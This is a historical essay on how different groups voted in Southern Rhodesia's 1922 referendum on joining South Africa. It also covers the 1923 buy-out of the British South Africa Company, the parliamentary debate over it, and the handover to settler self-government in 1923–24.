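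Responsible government won 12 of the 13 constituencies, losing only Marandellas, a farming district south-east of Salisbury, where Union won by 443 votes to 433. The overall split had hardly changed since the 1920 election, when opponents of responsible government took 39.4% of the vote. M. Elaine Lee, in her 1977 article for the Central Africa Historical Association, argues that many voters changed sides despite the similar totals. Many farmers and Afrikaners who had supported the Responsible Government Association in 1920 went over to Union, while most white workers and clerks stayed. But more than twice as many people voted in 1922 as in 1920, so a group could also seem to change sides because different members voted.

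### How Lee worked

Nobody counted the votes by occupation, sex or language. Lee had to infer how each group voted, and she used three main sources:

- The 1922 voters' rolls gave people's occupations, which she counted for each constituency.
- Returns from individual polling stations gave the votes in particular suburbs, mines and villages. Some were official, but others came from the Association's own polling agents, who marked some votes as unknown.
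- The Resident Commissioner had sent the High Commissioner a forecast on 9 October.

The polling station returns are incomplete. For example, there are none for the town of Umtali or Salisbury's railway suburbs. People also voted away from home. Farmers from the surrounding country came in to vote at Enkeldoorn, so the station there recorded 213 votes, although only about 100 voters on the roll gave the village as their address.

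The forecast was an informed guess. It expected 62% of the electorate to vote, and 70% of those to choose responsible government.

| Group | Number on the roll | Forecast share for responsible government |
|---|---|---|
| Men in agriculture | 3,050 | 40% |
| Men in commerce | 2,075 | 80% |
| Men in public services | 1,784 | 75% |
| Men in mining | 1,586 | 60% |
| Men on the railways | 1,370 | 85% |
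| Men in industry | 1,248 | 80% |
| Men in commercial services | 620 | 80% |
| Professional men | 540 | 50% |
| Women | 6,457 | 75% |

The Resident Commissioner predicted 8,074 votes for responsible government, which was 700 too few, and 3,500 for Union, which was 2,489 too few. His main mistake was therefore to underestimate how many Unionists would vote. He had also made his prediction before the South African envoys won over many railwaymen, and he later lowered his figure for that group.

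### Artisans, clerks and civil servants

Lee counts white artisans separately from their employers because miners and mine managers no longer voted alike. She puts artisans at about 24% of the men. Most of the larger mining centres supported responsible government, including Wankie (152 votes to 20), Arcturus (94 to 36) and Shamva (161 to 120). Four small mines chose Union by margins of one to eight votes.

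Umvuma, a mining and farming village, also voted for Union, by 189 to 147. Willoughby's Consolidated owned most of the buildings there, set the rents and held the local mining properties, which it let to small operators. Lee thinks the village's dependence on Willoughby's partly explains the result. Employers elsewhere had less success in influencing votes. Drummond Chaplin, the Company's Administrator, complained afterwards that "loyalty to employers in these matters is a thing of the past".

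Artisans had good economic reasons to stay out of South Africa. Their wages were on average 10% higher in Rhodesia, and most of them paid no income tax. They had also been forming trade unions since 1916, and Smuts's suppression of the Rand strike in early 1922 had turned many of them against him.

The constituency results fit this account only loosely. Lee ranks the 13 constituencies by the strength of their labour vote and again by their support for responsible government. The rank correlation between the two lists is about 0.54, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Hartley ranked first for labour and second for responsible government, but Bulawayo North, which gave responsible government its best result (68%), ranked only ninth for labour.

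Clerks and civil servants help explain the difference, since they lived mostly in the towns. Despite guarantees from both sides, civil servants had reason to worry about promotion under Union, and might have had to move south. J. G. McDonald, a leading Unionist, reported that "a large majority of civil servants and police" had voted for responsible government. Chaplin called members of the civil servants' union extremists for the cause. Both men had wanted Union, so they had no reason to exaggerate their opponents' popularity. Lowry adds that senior civil servants voted for Union, so the majority must have come from the lower ranks.

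The Resident Commissioner expected 80% of traders to support responsible government, but Lee lowers this to 60%, partly because prominent businessmen, including the president of the Bulawayo Chamber of Commerce, were Unionists. Union would have raised import duties and lowered railway rates, but Lee doubts that either change decided traders' votes, because they could pass higher costs on to their customers. Most traders had no ties to South African firms, and higher South African taxes probably mattered more to them.

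### Women

Women made up just over a third of the electoral roll. Lowry states that about 75% of them voted for responsible government, but he takes this figure from the Resident Commissioner's forecast, made 18 days before the vote and printed in Lee's article. He also quotes another historian's claim that Tawse Jollie won almost the entire female vote. There is no count of women's votes to support either claim.

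If women voted 75 to 25 for responsible government, as forecast, and turned out at the same rate as men, they supplied about 2,530 of the majority and men only about 250. But the forecast for the whole electorate was more than ten percentage points too high, so the one for women may have been too high as well.

It is fairly certain that most women voted for responsible government, because McDonald and Chaplin agreed on this. Lee thinks the most likely reason is that many women distrusted the Unionists' promise that they would keep the vote in South Africa, where women could not vote until 1930. The Association had also championed women's suffrage, and Coghlan had introduced it in the Legislative Council. Lee noticed that the roll often listed wives who qualified through their husbands' salaries but whose husbands had not registered.

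Chaplin thought that anti-Dutch feeling was especially strong among women. Lowry accepts that women were generally more racialist than men, while Lee doubts that anyone can establish it. Lowry quotes a letter that combines racial feeling with the demand for women's suffrage. In September 1922 a Mrs Blomefield told Coghlan it was an insult that women in the Union had no vote when Coloured people and male foreigners did. She wanted Rhodesia to stay out of the Union until white women there had the vote.

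Many wives presumably voted as their husbands did, but not all. Godfrey Huggins, the future prime minister, favoured Union, while his wife campaigned for responsible government.

### Farmers

Farmers had founded the Responsible Government Association, but the Resident Commissioner expected 60% of farmers to vote for Union. Lee finds that their votes depended largely on what they produced.

Cattle prices had collapsed, and the drought of 1922 forced ranchers to sell animals when there were almost no buyers. The local market was full, and sales to Kimberley and the Rand, the nearest large markets, were restricted. Rhodesia had no plant for exporting frozen or tinned meat. Tobacco growers also depended on South Africa, which had begun to encourage its own crop and to tax Rhodesian cigarette tobacco. Union would have removed the cattle restrictions and the tobacco tax.

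Maize growers sold most of their crop overseas and had little to gain from the South African market. The lower railway rates that attracted other producers threatened maize growers, because in a good year cheap South African maize could flood the Rhodesian market. They also feared losing their African workers to the Rand.

The station returns support this division. In the Mazoe district, the main maize country, five stations with mostly farming voters together voted 142 to 72 for responsible government, and only one, Benridge Farm, preferred Union. Nyabira, a tobacco centre north-west of Salisbury, voted 55 to 2 for Union. In Marandellas, the principal tobacco district, about seven in ten people on the roll were in farming.

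Support for Union varied even there. Headlands chose Union by 57 to 16, but the village of Marandellas split 64 to 63, and Wedza tied at 14 each. Some people in the district may have followed John McChlery, the Association's first president, who had switched to supporting Union. Lee thinks McChlery's change of mind had too little influence to explain the swing by itself.

### Afrikaners

Afrikaner areas voted heavily for Union. The figures for Chipinga and Melsetter are estimates from a local agent of the Association.

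| Polling station | Responsible government | Union |
|---|---|---|
| Chipinga | 13 | 74 |
| Melsetter | 11 | 22 |
| Enkeldoorn | 80 | 133 |
| Wildebeeste Laagte | 1 | 40 |

Wildebeeste Laagte is the clearest case, because 40 of the 41 voters on its roll were Afrikaners. At the other stations, English-speaking voters could account for much of the minority. The Association's supporters thought all 11 of their votes at Melsetter came from the Mount Selinda mission.

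This was a reversal from 1920, when the National Party in South Africa had told Afrikaners in Rhodesia to support the Association. Lee says that the party gave no such instruction in 1922, although it still opposed Rhodesia's entry into the Union, and that Coghlan vetoed a suggestion to ask for one. The Association's anti-Dutch campaign had also driven away some of its Afrikaner members. One agent reported that departing members gave this as their reason.

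Lee suggests that Afrikaners could account for almost half the Union vote, which is probably too high. It would mean nearly 3,000 votes from a community whose main church, the Dutch Reformed Church, had 6,537 members in 1921. Nearly half of those members would have had to vote for Union. As Lee notes, a high proportion were children, and some adults could not pass the literacy test.

Most Afrikaners in the country farmed, so it is hard to tell how much their votes reflected resentment of the campaign and how much the slump in cattle. But voters at Nyabira and some other polling stations with few Afrikaners also supported Union by large margins, which suggests that other farmers wanted access to the Rand market too.

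### African, Coloured and Indian voters

African, Coloured and Indian voters were a small part of the electorate. The Association reported that Coloured and Indian voters were "solid" for responsible government, and said in 1923 that African voters had supported it unanimously. Both statements come from a party describing its own support. Lee found a hint of disagreement in the *Rhodesian Church Record*, which reported that some Africans had asked English church members to vote for Union.

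It is still plausible that these voters generally favoured responsible government. The draft constitution left the Colonial Office some control over African affairs, and nobody could guarantee that a South African government would preserve existing rights. Lowry also points to the harsher colour bar in the Union. White people would control the government under either option, so a vote for responsible government could simply mean that these voters feared South Africa more. Missionaries seem to have reached a similar view, since the Empandeni mission in Matabeleland returned no votes for Union.

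### Lee's estimate for Bulawayo

After the result, Lee revised the Resident Commissioner's percentages and tested her new ones in two constituencies. This is her calculation for Bulawayo North, if everyone on the roll had voted:

| Group | On the roll | Assumed share for responsible government | Responsible government | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public services | 206 | 75% | 156 | 50 |
| Clerical | 277 | 80% | 222 | 55 |
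| Artisans | 268 | 80% | 216 | 52 |
| Railways | 68 | 40% | 27 | 41 |
| Professions | 249 | 50% | 124 | 124 |
| Commerce | 322 | 60% | 193 | 129 |
| Other | 228 | 60% | 137 | 91 |
| Unattached women | 103 | 75% | 78 | 25 |
| Total | 1,721 | | 1,153 | 567 |

Only 70.5% of the electorate voted. Multiplying both estimated totals by 0.705 gives about 813 votes for responsible government and 400 for Union, each within 13 votes of the actual result of 826 to 390. Lee regards this as demonstrating the estimate's accuracy.

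The test is much weaker than it looks. The calculation uses the actual turnout, so it predicts only how the votes split between the two sides. That split depends on eight assumed percentages, and a great many combinations of them would produce the same figure. Lee also already knew the result when she chose her percentages.

In the railway row, Lee assumed that 40% of railwaymen chose responsible government, where the original forecast had 85%. Restoring the 85% and changing nothing else gives an estimate of about 835 to 378, which overstates the true share for responsible government by about as much as Lee's estimate understated it. We therefore can't tell from the Bulawayo North result whether the railwaymen changed sides.

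Bulawayo South, which had five times as many railway voters, is a better test. Applying Lee's percentages there gives 63.5% for responsible government, and the actual result was 64%. (Her Union column adds up to 634 rather than the 614 she prints, but this makes little difference.) Putting the railwaymen's share back to 85% raises the prediction to 72%, clearly too high. The 85% figure could still fit if the shares for artisans, clerks and "other" voters were each lowered by 15 points. Raylton, the suburb that gave Lee her best evidence of a railway swing, is also in Bulawayo South, so its votes were already part of the result she was trying to match.

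Lee's percentages are still reasonable judgements, and the polling station results and the letters of people on both sides support many of them. But the close fit adds very little to that evidence.

### Did railwaymen and civil servants decide the result?

In *If Rhodesia Had Entered the Union in 1922*, Davies argues that Union lost mainly because neither railwaymen nor civil servants felt secure under the South African terms. He notes that the five constituencies in and around Bulawayo, the railway headquarters, and Salisbury, the capital, supplied 1,710 of the 2,785 votes in the majority against Union. A newspaper report after the vote also listed most railwaymen and junior civil servants among the opponents of Union.

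The geography does not prove much, because artisans, clerks and women were also concentrated in the towns. Outside the five constituencies, responsible government still won by 1,075 votes.

Lee rejects Davies's account of the railwaymen, relying heavily on Raylton, Bulawayo's railway suburb. Raylton voted for Union by 214 to 196, while the rest of Bulawayo South voted against it by 759 to 324. Only 203 of the 386 people on Raylton's roll were railway voters, so the suburb's result also includes their neighbours' votes. But if railway voters cast 203 of the 410 votes, most of them could have supported responsible government only if fewer than about 46% of their neighbours did. Most of those neighbours were artisans and clerks, who generally supported it strongly elsewhere, so Lee is probably right about Raylton.

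It is less certain that railwaymen elsewhere voted the same way. Raylton had only about 15% of the country's railway voters. Wankie also had many railway workers on its roll, and it voted overwhelmingly for responsible government. Lee thinks few of them voted there, because most lived along the line to Bulawayo, but she says only that most railwaymen "appear" to have chosen Union. Still, a count from one suburb and the reports of a late swing are better evidence than a newspaper's general impression.

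Davies also overestimates the size of the two groups. Using an official yearbook from 1930, he counts about 2,000 railwaymen and 2,150 civil servants, and says that with their wives they formed about 40% of the electorate. The 1922 figures show 1,370 railwaymen and 1,784 men in public services, a total of 3,154, or 17% of the roll. Even if every man had a wife on the roll, the total would be 6,308, or a third.

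Davies supposes that better South African terms would have persuaded 80% of the civil servants and half the railwaymen to vote for Union. He concludes that Union would then have won by more than responsible government actually did. The table tests this with the 1922 numbers and the average turnout, assuming that 25% of civil servants really voted for Union, as the Resident Commissioner forecast. To win, Union needed 1,393 voters to switch from the other side.

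| How railwaymen really voted | Who changes sides | Net gain for Union |
|---|---|---|
| 15% for Union (the forecast) | Men only | about 1,150 |
| 15% for Union (the forecast) | Men, each with a wife who votes the same way | about 2,290 |
| 60% for Union (Lee's estimate) | Men, each with a wife who votes the same way | about 1,330 |

Union wins only in the second case, and by less than Davies claims. That case also requires every man to have had a wife on the roll who agreed with him, which is unlikely. In the third case, Union falls just short, because half the railwaymen's votes would have been worse for Union than what it already had.

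Civil servants were clearly important to the result, but so was any other group that could have supplied 1,393 votes. Women could easily have supplied that many, and so could artisans and clerks together.

### Identity and economic interest

Cussans starts with how white Rhodesians saw South Africa rather than how each occupation voted. He argues that their sense of being different from white South Africans shows how complicated the "British world" was, a term historians use for the settler societies around the Empire that regarded themselves as British. He finds the idea useful but thinks its boundaries are too vague. South Africa was in the Empire, had a large British population and was offering generous terms, but most Rhodesian voters did not feel they belonged with it.

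Lowry also thinks economic self-interest alone cannot explain the vote, and that hostility to Afrikaners played a crucial part. He cites Sir Robert Tredgold, a young man in 1922, who later wrote that fear of Afrikaner domination was the main reason for the result. Tawse Jollie described the feeling more flatteringly as "a sort of super-British Imperialism" and a love of Rhodesia strong enough to count as national.

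Not all white people in the country shared this identity. In *Some Are More White Than Others*, a study of immigration policy, Mlambo (2000) finds that ethnic chauvinism kept settler society sharply divided. Campaigners who spoke of the Rhodesian character usually meant that of English-speaking settlers, though the 40 Union voters at Wildebeeste Laagte were white Rhodesians too.

Identity also does little to explain why English speakers disagreed with each other. Lee says that 90% of Raylton's railwaymen were British, and they seem to have chosen Union after the South African envoys talked to them about their jobs. Markets divided the maize growers of Mazoe from the tobacco growers of Nyabira more than origins did. Economic interest explains both cases better.

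The views of settlers from South Africa are harder to explain by economic interests. According to a letter of August 1922 that Lee quotes, those from the Cape mostly favoured Union, "but those from Natal are all against it". There is no obvious reason why the two groups should have had different economic interests in Rhodesia. Natal was a mainly English-speaking province that had joined a largely Afrikaans-speaking country, and settlers from there may not have wanted to repeat the experience. However, the letter is one man's impression, and he allowed for "outstanding exceptions" among the Cape people.

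For many voters the two motives were the same. A clerk who spoke only English could resent Dutch as a foreign language and also fear that it would keep him from being promoted. Jeannie Boggie, who campaigned for the Association, remembered a schoolboy who asked her for a badge. In Lowry's retelling, the boy said that Rhodesians could manage their own affairs and that he did not want to learn Dutch to get a government job. Boggie published the story 35 years later and may have embellished it, but plenty of adults had the same two reasons.

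Lee and Cussans therefore disagree less than they seem to. Lee rejects "British instincts" as the main cause, but she accepts that self-government appealed to settlers for its own sake and that many feared Afrikaner nationalism. Cussans's newspapers and letters show how settlers talked about South Africa, but not what decided 8,774 votes. A sense of being different probably gave responsible government its broad support among English speakers, but those with a strong enough reason, such as cattle they could not sell, still voted for union.

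Shifts in opinion during 1922 also suggest that identity alone did not decide the vote. Tawse Jollie believed that her side would have won by more if the vote had come earlier in the year, before debt and drought had worn people down. McDonald thought that another two months would have changed the result in the Unionists' favour, and Chaplin expected more farmers to change sides if the depression continued. Chaplin blamed the timing on Churchill, who had dropped Milner's plan to wait for the 1923 election.

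## The 1923 settlement: who paid the Company, and for what

The October 1922 referendum decided who would govern Southern Rhodesia, but not how much the Company would receive for giving it up or who would pay. Hansard (1922) records that in July Churchill told Wedgwood that work on the deductions from the Cave award would wait until the settlers had voted. Wedgwood thought it unfair to hold a referendum when voters did not know what liability they were taking on. Churchill replied that he had been inclined to favour more delay, but that the elected members wanted the vote as soon as possible.

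The draft constitution, which voters could read, provided for repaying the Company's net deficits out of future land sales, not in cash. William Ormsby-Gore, who had become the junior colonial minister in November 1922, confirmed this the following April (Hansard, 1923). The public buildings were a separate cost. Hansard (1922) puts their total value at about £830,000 in March 1918, but this includes buildings that taxpayers had funded since 1914, for which the Company had given up compensation. The draft required any money advanced to buy the buildings to be repaid within 12 months, so the colony could have faced a large bill in its first year.

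### The Company's petition

Repayment out of land sales would have been slow. At the Company's pre-war average price of 1s. 8d. an acre, about £3.1 million of the Cave award would have remained after deductions. To pay that, the new government would have had to sell about 37 million of the roughly 50 million acres left. The award earned no interest, so the shareholders would have lost money every year they waited.

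The Company responded with a Petition of Right, which let a subject sue the Crown with the Crown's consent. The Company could still argue its case because the Privy Council had not fixed the terms of repayment and Lord Cave's commission had not decided who should pay.

Some MPs thought the Company had given up the right to object, because it had promised in writing, before the commission was set up, to accept its findings. In July 1923 F. C. Linfield asked whether anyone had reminded the Company of this promise. Ormsby-Gore replied that the award bound both sides, but that the talks then under way concerned the issues in the petition (Hansard, 1923). He was probably right to separate the award from the petition, since the Company could accept Cave's figure and still object to waiting for land sales to cover it.

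Ministers did not want to fight the case. Ormsby-Gore told the Commons that he did not know exactly what a Petition of Right meant here, but understood that it meant two years' litigation (Hansard, 1923). The government had invited the settlers to choose, and he thought it was bound in honour to give them the government they had chosen, which was due to take over on 1 October 1923. If the lawsuit was still running then, the settlers' new ministers would take office without proper control of the land, which the 1918 ruling had tied to the repayment of the debt.

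The deductions could have caused further disputes. On 2 July, Wedgwood asked about 50,000 acres that the Company had granted to the Northumberland mining syndicate in 1892, before it conquered the Ndebele. According to Hansard, Ormsby-Gore answered that the Company presumably thought it was acting under the Lippert Concession, which the Privy Council later found worthless as a title deed. He said the syndicate had since abandoned most of the land, and nobody could now question grants made before the conquest. Wedgwood then asked whether the Company had received anything in return, and Ormsby-Gore said, "I forget about that." Officials still had to value nearly 16 million acres of non-cash grants.

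The Company's claim to land in Northern Rhodesia was a separate legal question, and white settlers had protested against the claim. Lord Buxton's committee had unanimously recommended that the Privy Council rule on it, as the Council had done for Southern Rhodesia. In July 1922 ministers were still examining how to arrange this, but a year later they were negotiating with the Company instead.

### The terms of July 1923

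The Duke of Devonshire, by then Colonial Secretary, announced an agreement covering both territories on 12 July. He explained that the talks had to include the elected members of the Legislative Council because only they could speak for Southern Rhodesia's future government (Hansard 1923). Africans had no representatives of their own. Ten days earlier, Ormsby-Gore had told MPs that the government was carefully watching the interests of Africans in Northern Rhodesia.

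Ormsby-Gore gave most of the figures in the Commons on 23 July, and Hansard (1923) prints them.

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Britain pays the Company on 1 October 1923 | £3,750,000 |
| Southern Rhodesia pays Britain | £2,000,000 |
| Net cost to Britain | £1,750,000 |
| War advances that Britain stops claiming | £1,953,826, of which £332,695 had come back as interest |
| Britain pays the Company towards governing Northern Rhodesia in 1923–24 | up to £50,000 |

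The war advances had paid for the Company's extraordinary military spending, including the Rhodesian forces in the campaign against German East Africa. With interest, they had cost Britain £1,621,131. Nobody had decided how much of this Britain would try to recover. If all of it was recoverable, the settlement cost Britain about £3.4 million in total. Churchill had not expected British taxpayers to pay anything.

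Two days later Ormsby-Gore gave a different figure for the colony's payment. He said £2,300,000 was due back from Southern Rhodesia on 1 January, leaving Britain a net cost of roughly £1.5 million. He did not explain the extra £300,000. It equals two years of the £150,000 development loan that Milner had offered, so he may have been including its repayment.

The Spectator (1923) reported that Southern Rhodesia was to borrow the £2 million. Coghlan had told Lord Cave's commission that the Rhodesian people would in no circumstances accept liability for the Company's debts. Under the settlement he could say that they had not accepted it, because the colony was formally paying for about 50 million acres and the public buildings. In 1921 he had thought the country could support a debt of the same amount.

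The price was just under 10d. an acre, including buildings, less than half what the Company's land had fetched before the war. Lord Buxton called it a very fair bargain and congratulated Southern Rhodesia. He added that the colony could now borrow more cheaply than a year or so earlier. Reports from Bulawayo in the Waikato Times' *Rhodesian Affairs* (1923) described the settlement as "quite satisfactory to Rhodesia".

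These reactions ignored the people who already lived on the land. In April an MP named Bonwick had asked whether "unalienated" in practice meant land that only Africans had occupied, and whether the occupants could have the first right to buy it by instalments. Ormsby-Gore did not answer the first question. On the second, he said that nothing prevented Africans from buying land, but that Bonwick's plan would not make the sales easier. The new government would receive the money from those sales, and Africans would help repay the loan through their taxes.

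### What the Company sold and what it kept

The Spectator wrote, accurately, that the government was buying out the Company's "political interests", though the phrase covered less than it may suggest. The Company gave up its powers of government in both territories, its claim to repayment of the deficits, the petition, and its public works and buildings. In Southern Rhodesia it also gave up control of the unalienated land, which it had never owned.

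The Company kept its business. *Europe and Africa* lists 4 million acres in Southern Rhodesia and 2.5 million in North-Eastern Rhodesia, along with township plots, irrigation works and livestock. The Company also kept its railway interests and the mineral rights in both territories. Clause 33 of the charter had always separated the Company's government from its business.

The Company also kept an income from land it surrendered in the north. On 23 July Charles Buxton, an MP, asked whether it would receive half the produce of land sales in Northern Rhodesia for 40 years. Ormsby-Gore confirmed that it would, but said the share was half the *net revenue* from unalienated land, not only from sales. The final agreement, quoted in Hansard's *North Western Rhodesia Land Sales*, gave the Company half of what the Crown received from selling or leasing land in North-Western Rhodesia up to 1 April 1965,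 after deducting the costs of managing the land and collecting the money.

The clause defined North-Western Rhodesia by its boundaries before 1911, when Britain joined it to North-Eastern Rhodesia. The territory contained about 76 million unalienated acres, more than the colony was buying in the south. It also included the site near Lusaka that officials later chose for Northern Rhodesia's new capital, so the Company was entitled to half the net proceeds from Crown land sold there. The clause did not cover North-Eastern Rhodesia, where, according to Ormsby-Gore, the government regarded the land as if it belonged to Africans.

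Under the terms, the government also promised not to assist new railways that would compete unduly with the Company's existing lines. Wedgwood thought that Northern Rhodesia's trade would naturally run to the mouth of the Zambezi or west to Angola, and asked whether the clause would block railways in those directions. Ormsby-Gore said it would not. Wedgwood replied that the shareholders would read the document as a lawyer would and might find restrictions that ministers had not intended.

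### Was the Company "cut to the bone"?

Lord Buxton told the House of Lords that the Company had been "cut to the bone" and had received the minimum of compensation for what it was giving up, though he thought it was wise to accept. He knew the Company well from his years as High Commissioner, and in the same speech he praised its administration as efficient and courteous. But he had received the terms only moments before he spoke. The Spectator similarly thought the Company might have expected one of the larger sums that Lord Cave or Smuts had named.

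Neither sum is directly comparable with the £3,750,000.

| | Cave award, 1921 | Smuts's offer, 1922 | Settlement, 1923 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum for the Company | £4,435,225, before deductions for land | £6,836,500, including interest | £3,750,000 |
| Railways | Company keeps them | South Africa buys them | Company keeps them |
| Minerals | Company keeps them | Company keeps them for the time being | Company keeps them |
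| Britain's claim for war advances | Still open | Dropped | Dropped |

The Company received £685,225 less in cash than the full Cave award. But deductions for land would have cancelled that difference if the land had been valued at just over 10d. an acre, about half the average price of the Company's pre-war sales. The Company could also have charged separately for public buildings. If it had obtained the whole £830,000 for them, the break-even valuation would have risen to about 1s. 11d. an acre. At 1s. 8d., the Company would have done slightly better under the old arrangement, but it would have had to wait for the money without interest. At the 7s. 6d. that Wedgwood had cited, it would have done far worse under that arrangement.

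These sums exclude the war advances, worth up to £1.6 million to the Company, and its share of land revenue in North-Western Rhodesia. They also exclude anything it might have won for its land claims and past deficits in Northern Rhodesia, since no court had ruled on either. Even so, Buxton's phrase describes the cash payment better than it describes the whole settlement.

Smuts had offered £3,086,500 more, but his offer included the railways. The shareholders would break even if their railway interests were worth about that much. Some critics had thought Smuts's offer too generous. In July 1922 one MP complained on behalf of his party that South Africa was giving the Company far more than it was "judicially entitled to", at the expense of both settlers and Africans (Hansard, 1922).

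### The debate in the Commons

MPs had expected a proper discussion of the new constitution. In April Charles Roberts reminded the government that it had repeatedly promised one, and asked for a day or part of a day. Stanley Baldwin, soon to be prime minister, replied that the government would need to ask for extra money and that MPs could debate the subject then (Hansard 1923). In the main debate, on 25 July, MPs had about five hours to cover Rhodesia and the rest of the colonial empire. They spent much of that time on Kenya, and the final vote was on a motion that an MP had moved after a speech about Kenya.

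Ormsby-Gore defended the payment as a debt to the Crown's agent. He said Britain was paying in one sum what it would otherwise have paid in grants over the years. He also said he had driven as hard a bargain as he could for the taxpayer, and that the shareholders, who had approved the terms unanimously the day before, thought the government had been very hard on them.

He argued that the settlement was fair because the share price had stayed still, when it would have risen if the government had paid too much and fallen if it had paid too little. This was a weak test, because a steady price suggested that investors had received roughly what they expected, and they could have expected an overpayment as easily as a fair payment. The shares had also risen from 10s. in October 1921 to 13s. by July 1923.

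Wedgwood, who had attacked the Company's claims for years, congratulated the government. He thought the settlement cleared Britain of the charge that it had sacrificed African rights to save money. In his view, most of Britain's net payment of £1,750,000 went to buy back Africans' rights to their own land in Northern Rhodesia. He complained that Britain should never have let those rights go, and blamed an old Colonial Office letter that had confirmed the Company's concession from Lewanika, the king of Barotseland. He wanted a land law for Northern Rhodesia like the one in Tanganyika, which reserved the land for its African inhabitants.

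He objected mainly to the railway clause and the clause on the Company's minerals in the north. He found the wording on minerals vague, and asked whether it covered royalties from mines already at work and what the rights were worth. Rhodesia's Labour Party had protested about both clauses. His question about value was a good one, because the government had recognised the rights without a court ruling on them. The Company still had an interest in Northern Rhodesia's mineral royalties in 1949, when it reached a new agreement over them with the territory's government (Hansard, 1949).

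Wedgwood was glad that Southern Rhodesia's settlers had stayed out of the Union, but he thought the constitution did too little for Africans. Ministers had always told MPs that Africans could vote on the same roll as whites, yet he estimated that about 50 actually could. He proposed giving Africans special representatives in the legislature until they could protect themselves with their own votes.

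Another MP, probably Charles Roberts, also welcomed the settlement. He had no enthusiasm for long litigation and thought the cost was not "too onerous for the British taxpayer" (Hansard, 1923). Now that the Secretary of State controlled the land, he said, there should be ample reserves for Africans and some chance for them to buy land elsewhere. He also suggested a board to study how African farmers could produce more.

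His first request fitted Northern Rhodesia better than Southern Rhodesia. In the north, the Crown was taking over the Company's land rights, and Ormsby-Gore said it wanted them partly to mark out adequate reserves. In Southern Rhodesia, the settlers' government was buying the land outside the reserves. On 31 July, an MP asked for a land board to protect African reserves in Kenya and Rhodesia. According to Hansard (1923), the answer for Southern Rhodesia was that the new government would administer the land, subject to the constitution's provisions on African affairs.

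### The Company's finances when it stopped governing

By September 1923 the Company's share capital stood at £8,768,000. *Europe and Africa*, which draws on a report in *The Times*, calculates that the public had put in nearly £14.5 million, including loans and the premiums some buyers paid for their shares.

Ormsby-Gore told the Commons that the Company had not made one penny of profit or paid investors one penny in dividends. He was right about the dividends, but the Company had made a profit. *Europe and Africa* reports that its revenue exceeded its expenses by £307,000 in the 18 months to 30 September 1923, and that it had built up a credit balance of £1,012,000. The Company used part of this balance to pay its first dividend, of between 2% and 3%.

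The Company then used £2,192,000 of the government's payment to return capital to its shareholders, which reduced the share capital to £6,576,000. Shareholders received a quarter of the face value of their shares, or five shillings in the pound. An investor who had bought at £8 in 1895 had still lost nearly everything, while one who had bought at ten shillings in 1921 recovered half the price and kept the shares. The Spectator's *Financial Notes* (1923) made a similar distinction in July between those who had bought on Rhodes's advice 30 years earlier and more recent investors.

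According to the same article, the Company expected to have just over £7 million in cash and investments once the government had paid. It would also have nearly 2 million shares in the Rhodesia Railways Trust, its land, and mineral rights that had earned a net £129,000 in the past year. It owed £1.25 million on debentures, a form of long-term loan.

At 13s. each, the Company's £1 shares were worth about £5.7 million altogether, about the same as its cash and investments minus the debentures. Unless the Company had other large debts, investors seem to have been paying almost nothing for the railway shares, the land and the minerals of two territories. The Spectator was more hopeful. It suggested that the minerals might become quite valuable, and that the Company could concentrate on its commercial work once it no longer had to govern.

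### The transfer of power, September and October 1923

The Crown issued the Letters Patent on 1 September. Sir John Chancellor, the first Governor, had governed Mauritius and Trinidad. He was due to leave Britain that week to proclaim the constitution and invite one of the settlers' leaders to become prime minister.

On 12 September the Crown formally annexed Southern Rhodesia, one day short of 33 years after the Company's column raised the flag at Salisbury. *Europe and Africa* says the Crown annexed "the Rhodesias", but the government planned a later date for Northern Rhodesia.

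The Crown and the Company signed their agreement on 29 September 1923. Hansard (1928) records an MP asking whether another business, the North Charterland Exploration Company, had known about one of the agreement's clauses or authorised the Company to accept it on North Charterland's behalf. Leopold Amery, by then a cabinet minister, could not say, but pointed out that the government had published the proposed terms in July 1923.

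Responsible government began in Southern Rhodesia on 1 October 1923, the day Britain's payment of £3,750,000 fell due. The Company governed Northern Rhodesia for another six months, until the Crown took over on 1 April 1924.

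## What replaced Company rule after 1923

Charles Coghlan became Southern Rhodesia's first prime minister on 1 October 1923. White workers and clerks had helped him win the referendum, but by the colony's first assembly election in 1924, he had broken with the Labour Party and accepted former Unionists and Company men as his candidates.

### The 1924 election

Some Unionists at first hoped to bring the new government down. In November 1922 J. G. McDonald telegraphed the Company that Smuts wanted their association to continue and would keep his offer to the Company open. Smuts expected responsible government to last two years "if things are well handled". Dougal Malcolm advised against this. McDonald then changed his approach, and in July 1923 he asked the mining and landowning companies to help elect "as many sound thinking men as we can", whatever their party.

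Coghlan was willing to work with such men. In her article for the Central Africa Historical Association, Lee finds that he did not want to alienate the companies and liked neither the farmers nor Labour. But he wrote in November 1922 that he would not risk Labour's support until the Unionists had shown by their actions that they had dropped Union. The Unionists gave up their party after failing to relaunch it under a new name.

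The alliance with Labour broke down because Coghlan refused to consider a Labour leader named Stewart for the cabinet and the two parties quarrelled over which seats each should contest. When the Globe and Phoenix mine would not let its manager stand for election, Coghlan complained that his party might have to take "other men, however good, such as labourites". Labour fought the election alone, took 14.7% of the vote and won no seats. Lee thinks that Coghlan's party, now called the Rhodesian Party, benefited from having won self-government, and that many settlers wanted unity so that the new system would succeed. The trade unions had also declined by 1924, which left Labour without a strong organisation.

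Lee names several former opponents and Company men who entered the assembly that year.

| Elected in 1924 | Background |
|---|---|
| C. F. Birney | General manager of Rhodesia Railways, former Unionist |
| Godfrey Huggins | Former Unionist, prime minister from 1933 |
| W. M. Longden | Former Unionist |
| "Wankie" Thomson | Former Unionist |
| Sir Percy Fynn | The Company's former treasurer |
| Sir Ernest Montagu | Former Company official, elected as an Independent |
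| Percy Inskipp | Manager of the Company's commercial business, elected at a by-election |

Lee concludes that the party had exchanged its farming and Labour allies for "a firm association" with former Unionists and the mining sector. The appointments to the first government support her conclusion, but not all of them are evidence of business influence. The Company had been the government, so anyone with experience of running the colony's treasury had worked for it. Fynn and Sir Francis Newton, both former treasurers, joined the first government, but their appointments may show only that the colony needed experienced officials.

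Birney and Inskipp are clearer cases, because the Company controlled the railways that Birney managed, and Inskipp had run its commercial business. Lee calls Inskipp a former manager by 1924. But the Company's 1936 exhibition souvenir, *The Story of Rhodesia Told in a Series of Pictures*, says he held the post until 1928. If that is right, he sat in the assembly while managing the Company's business in the colony.

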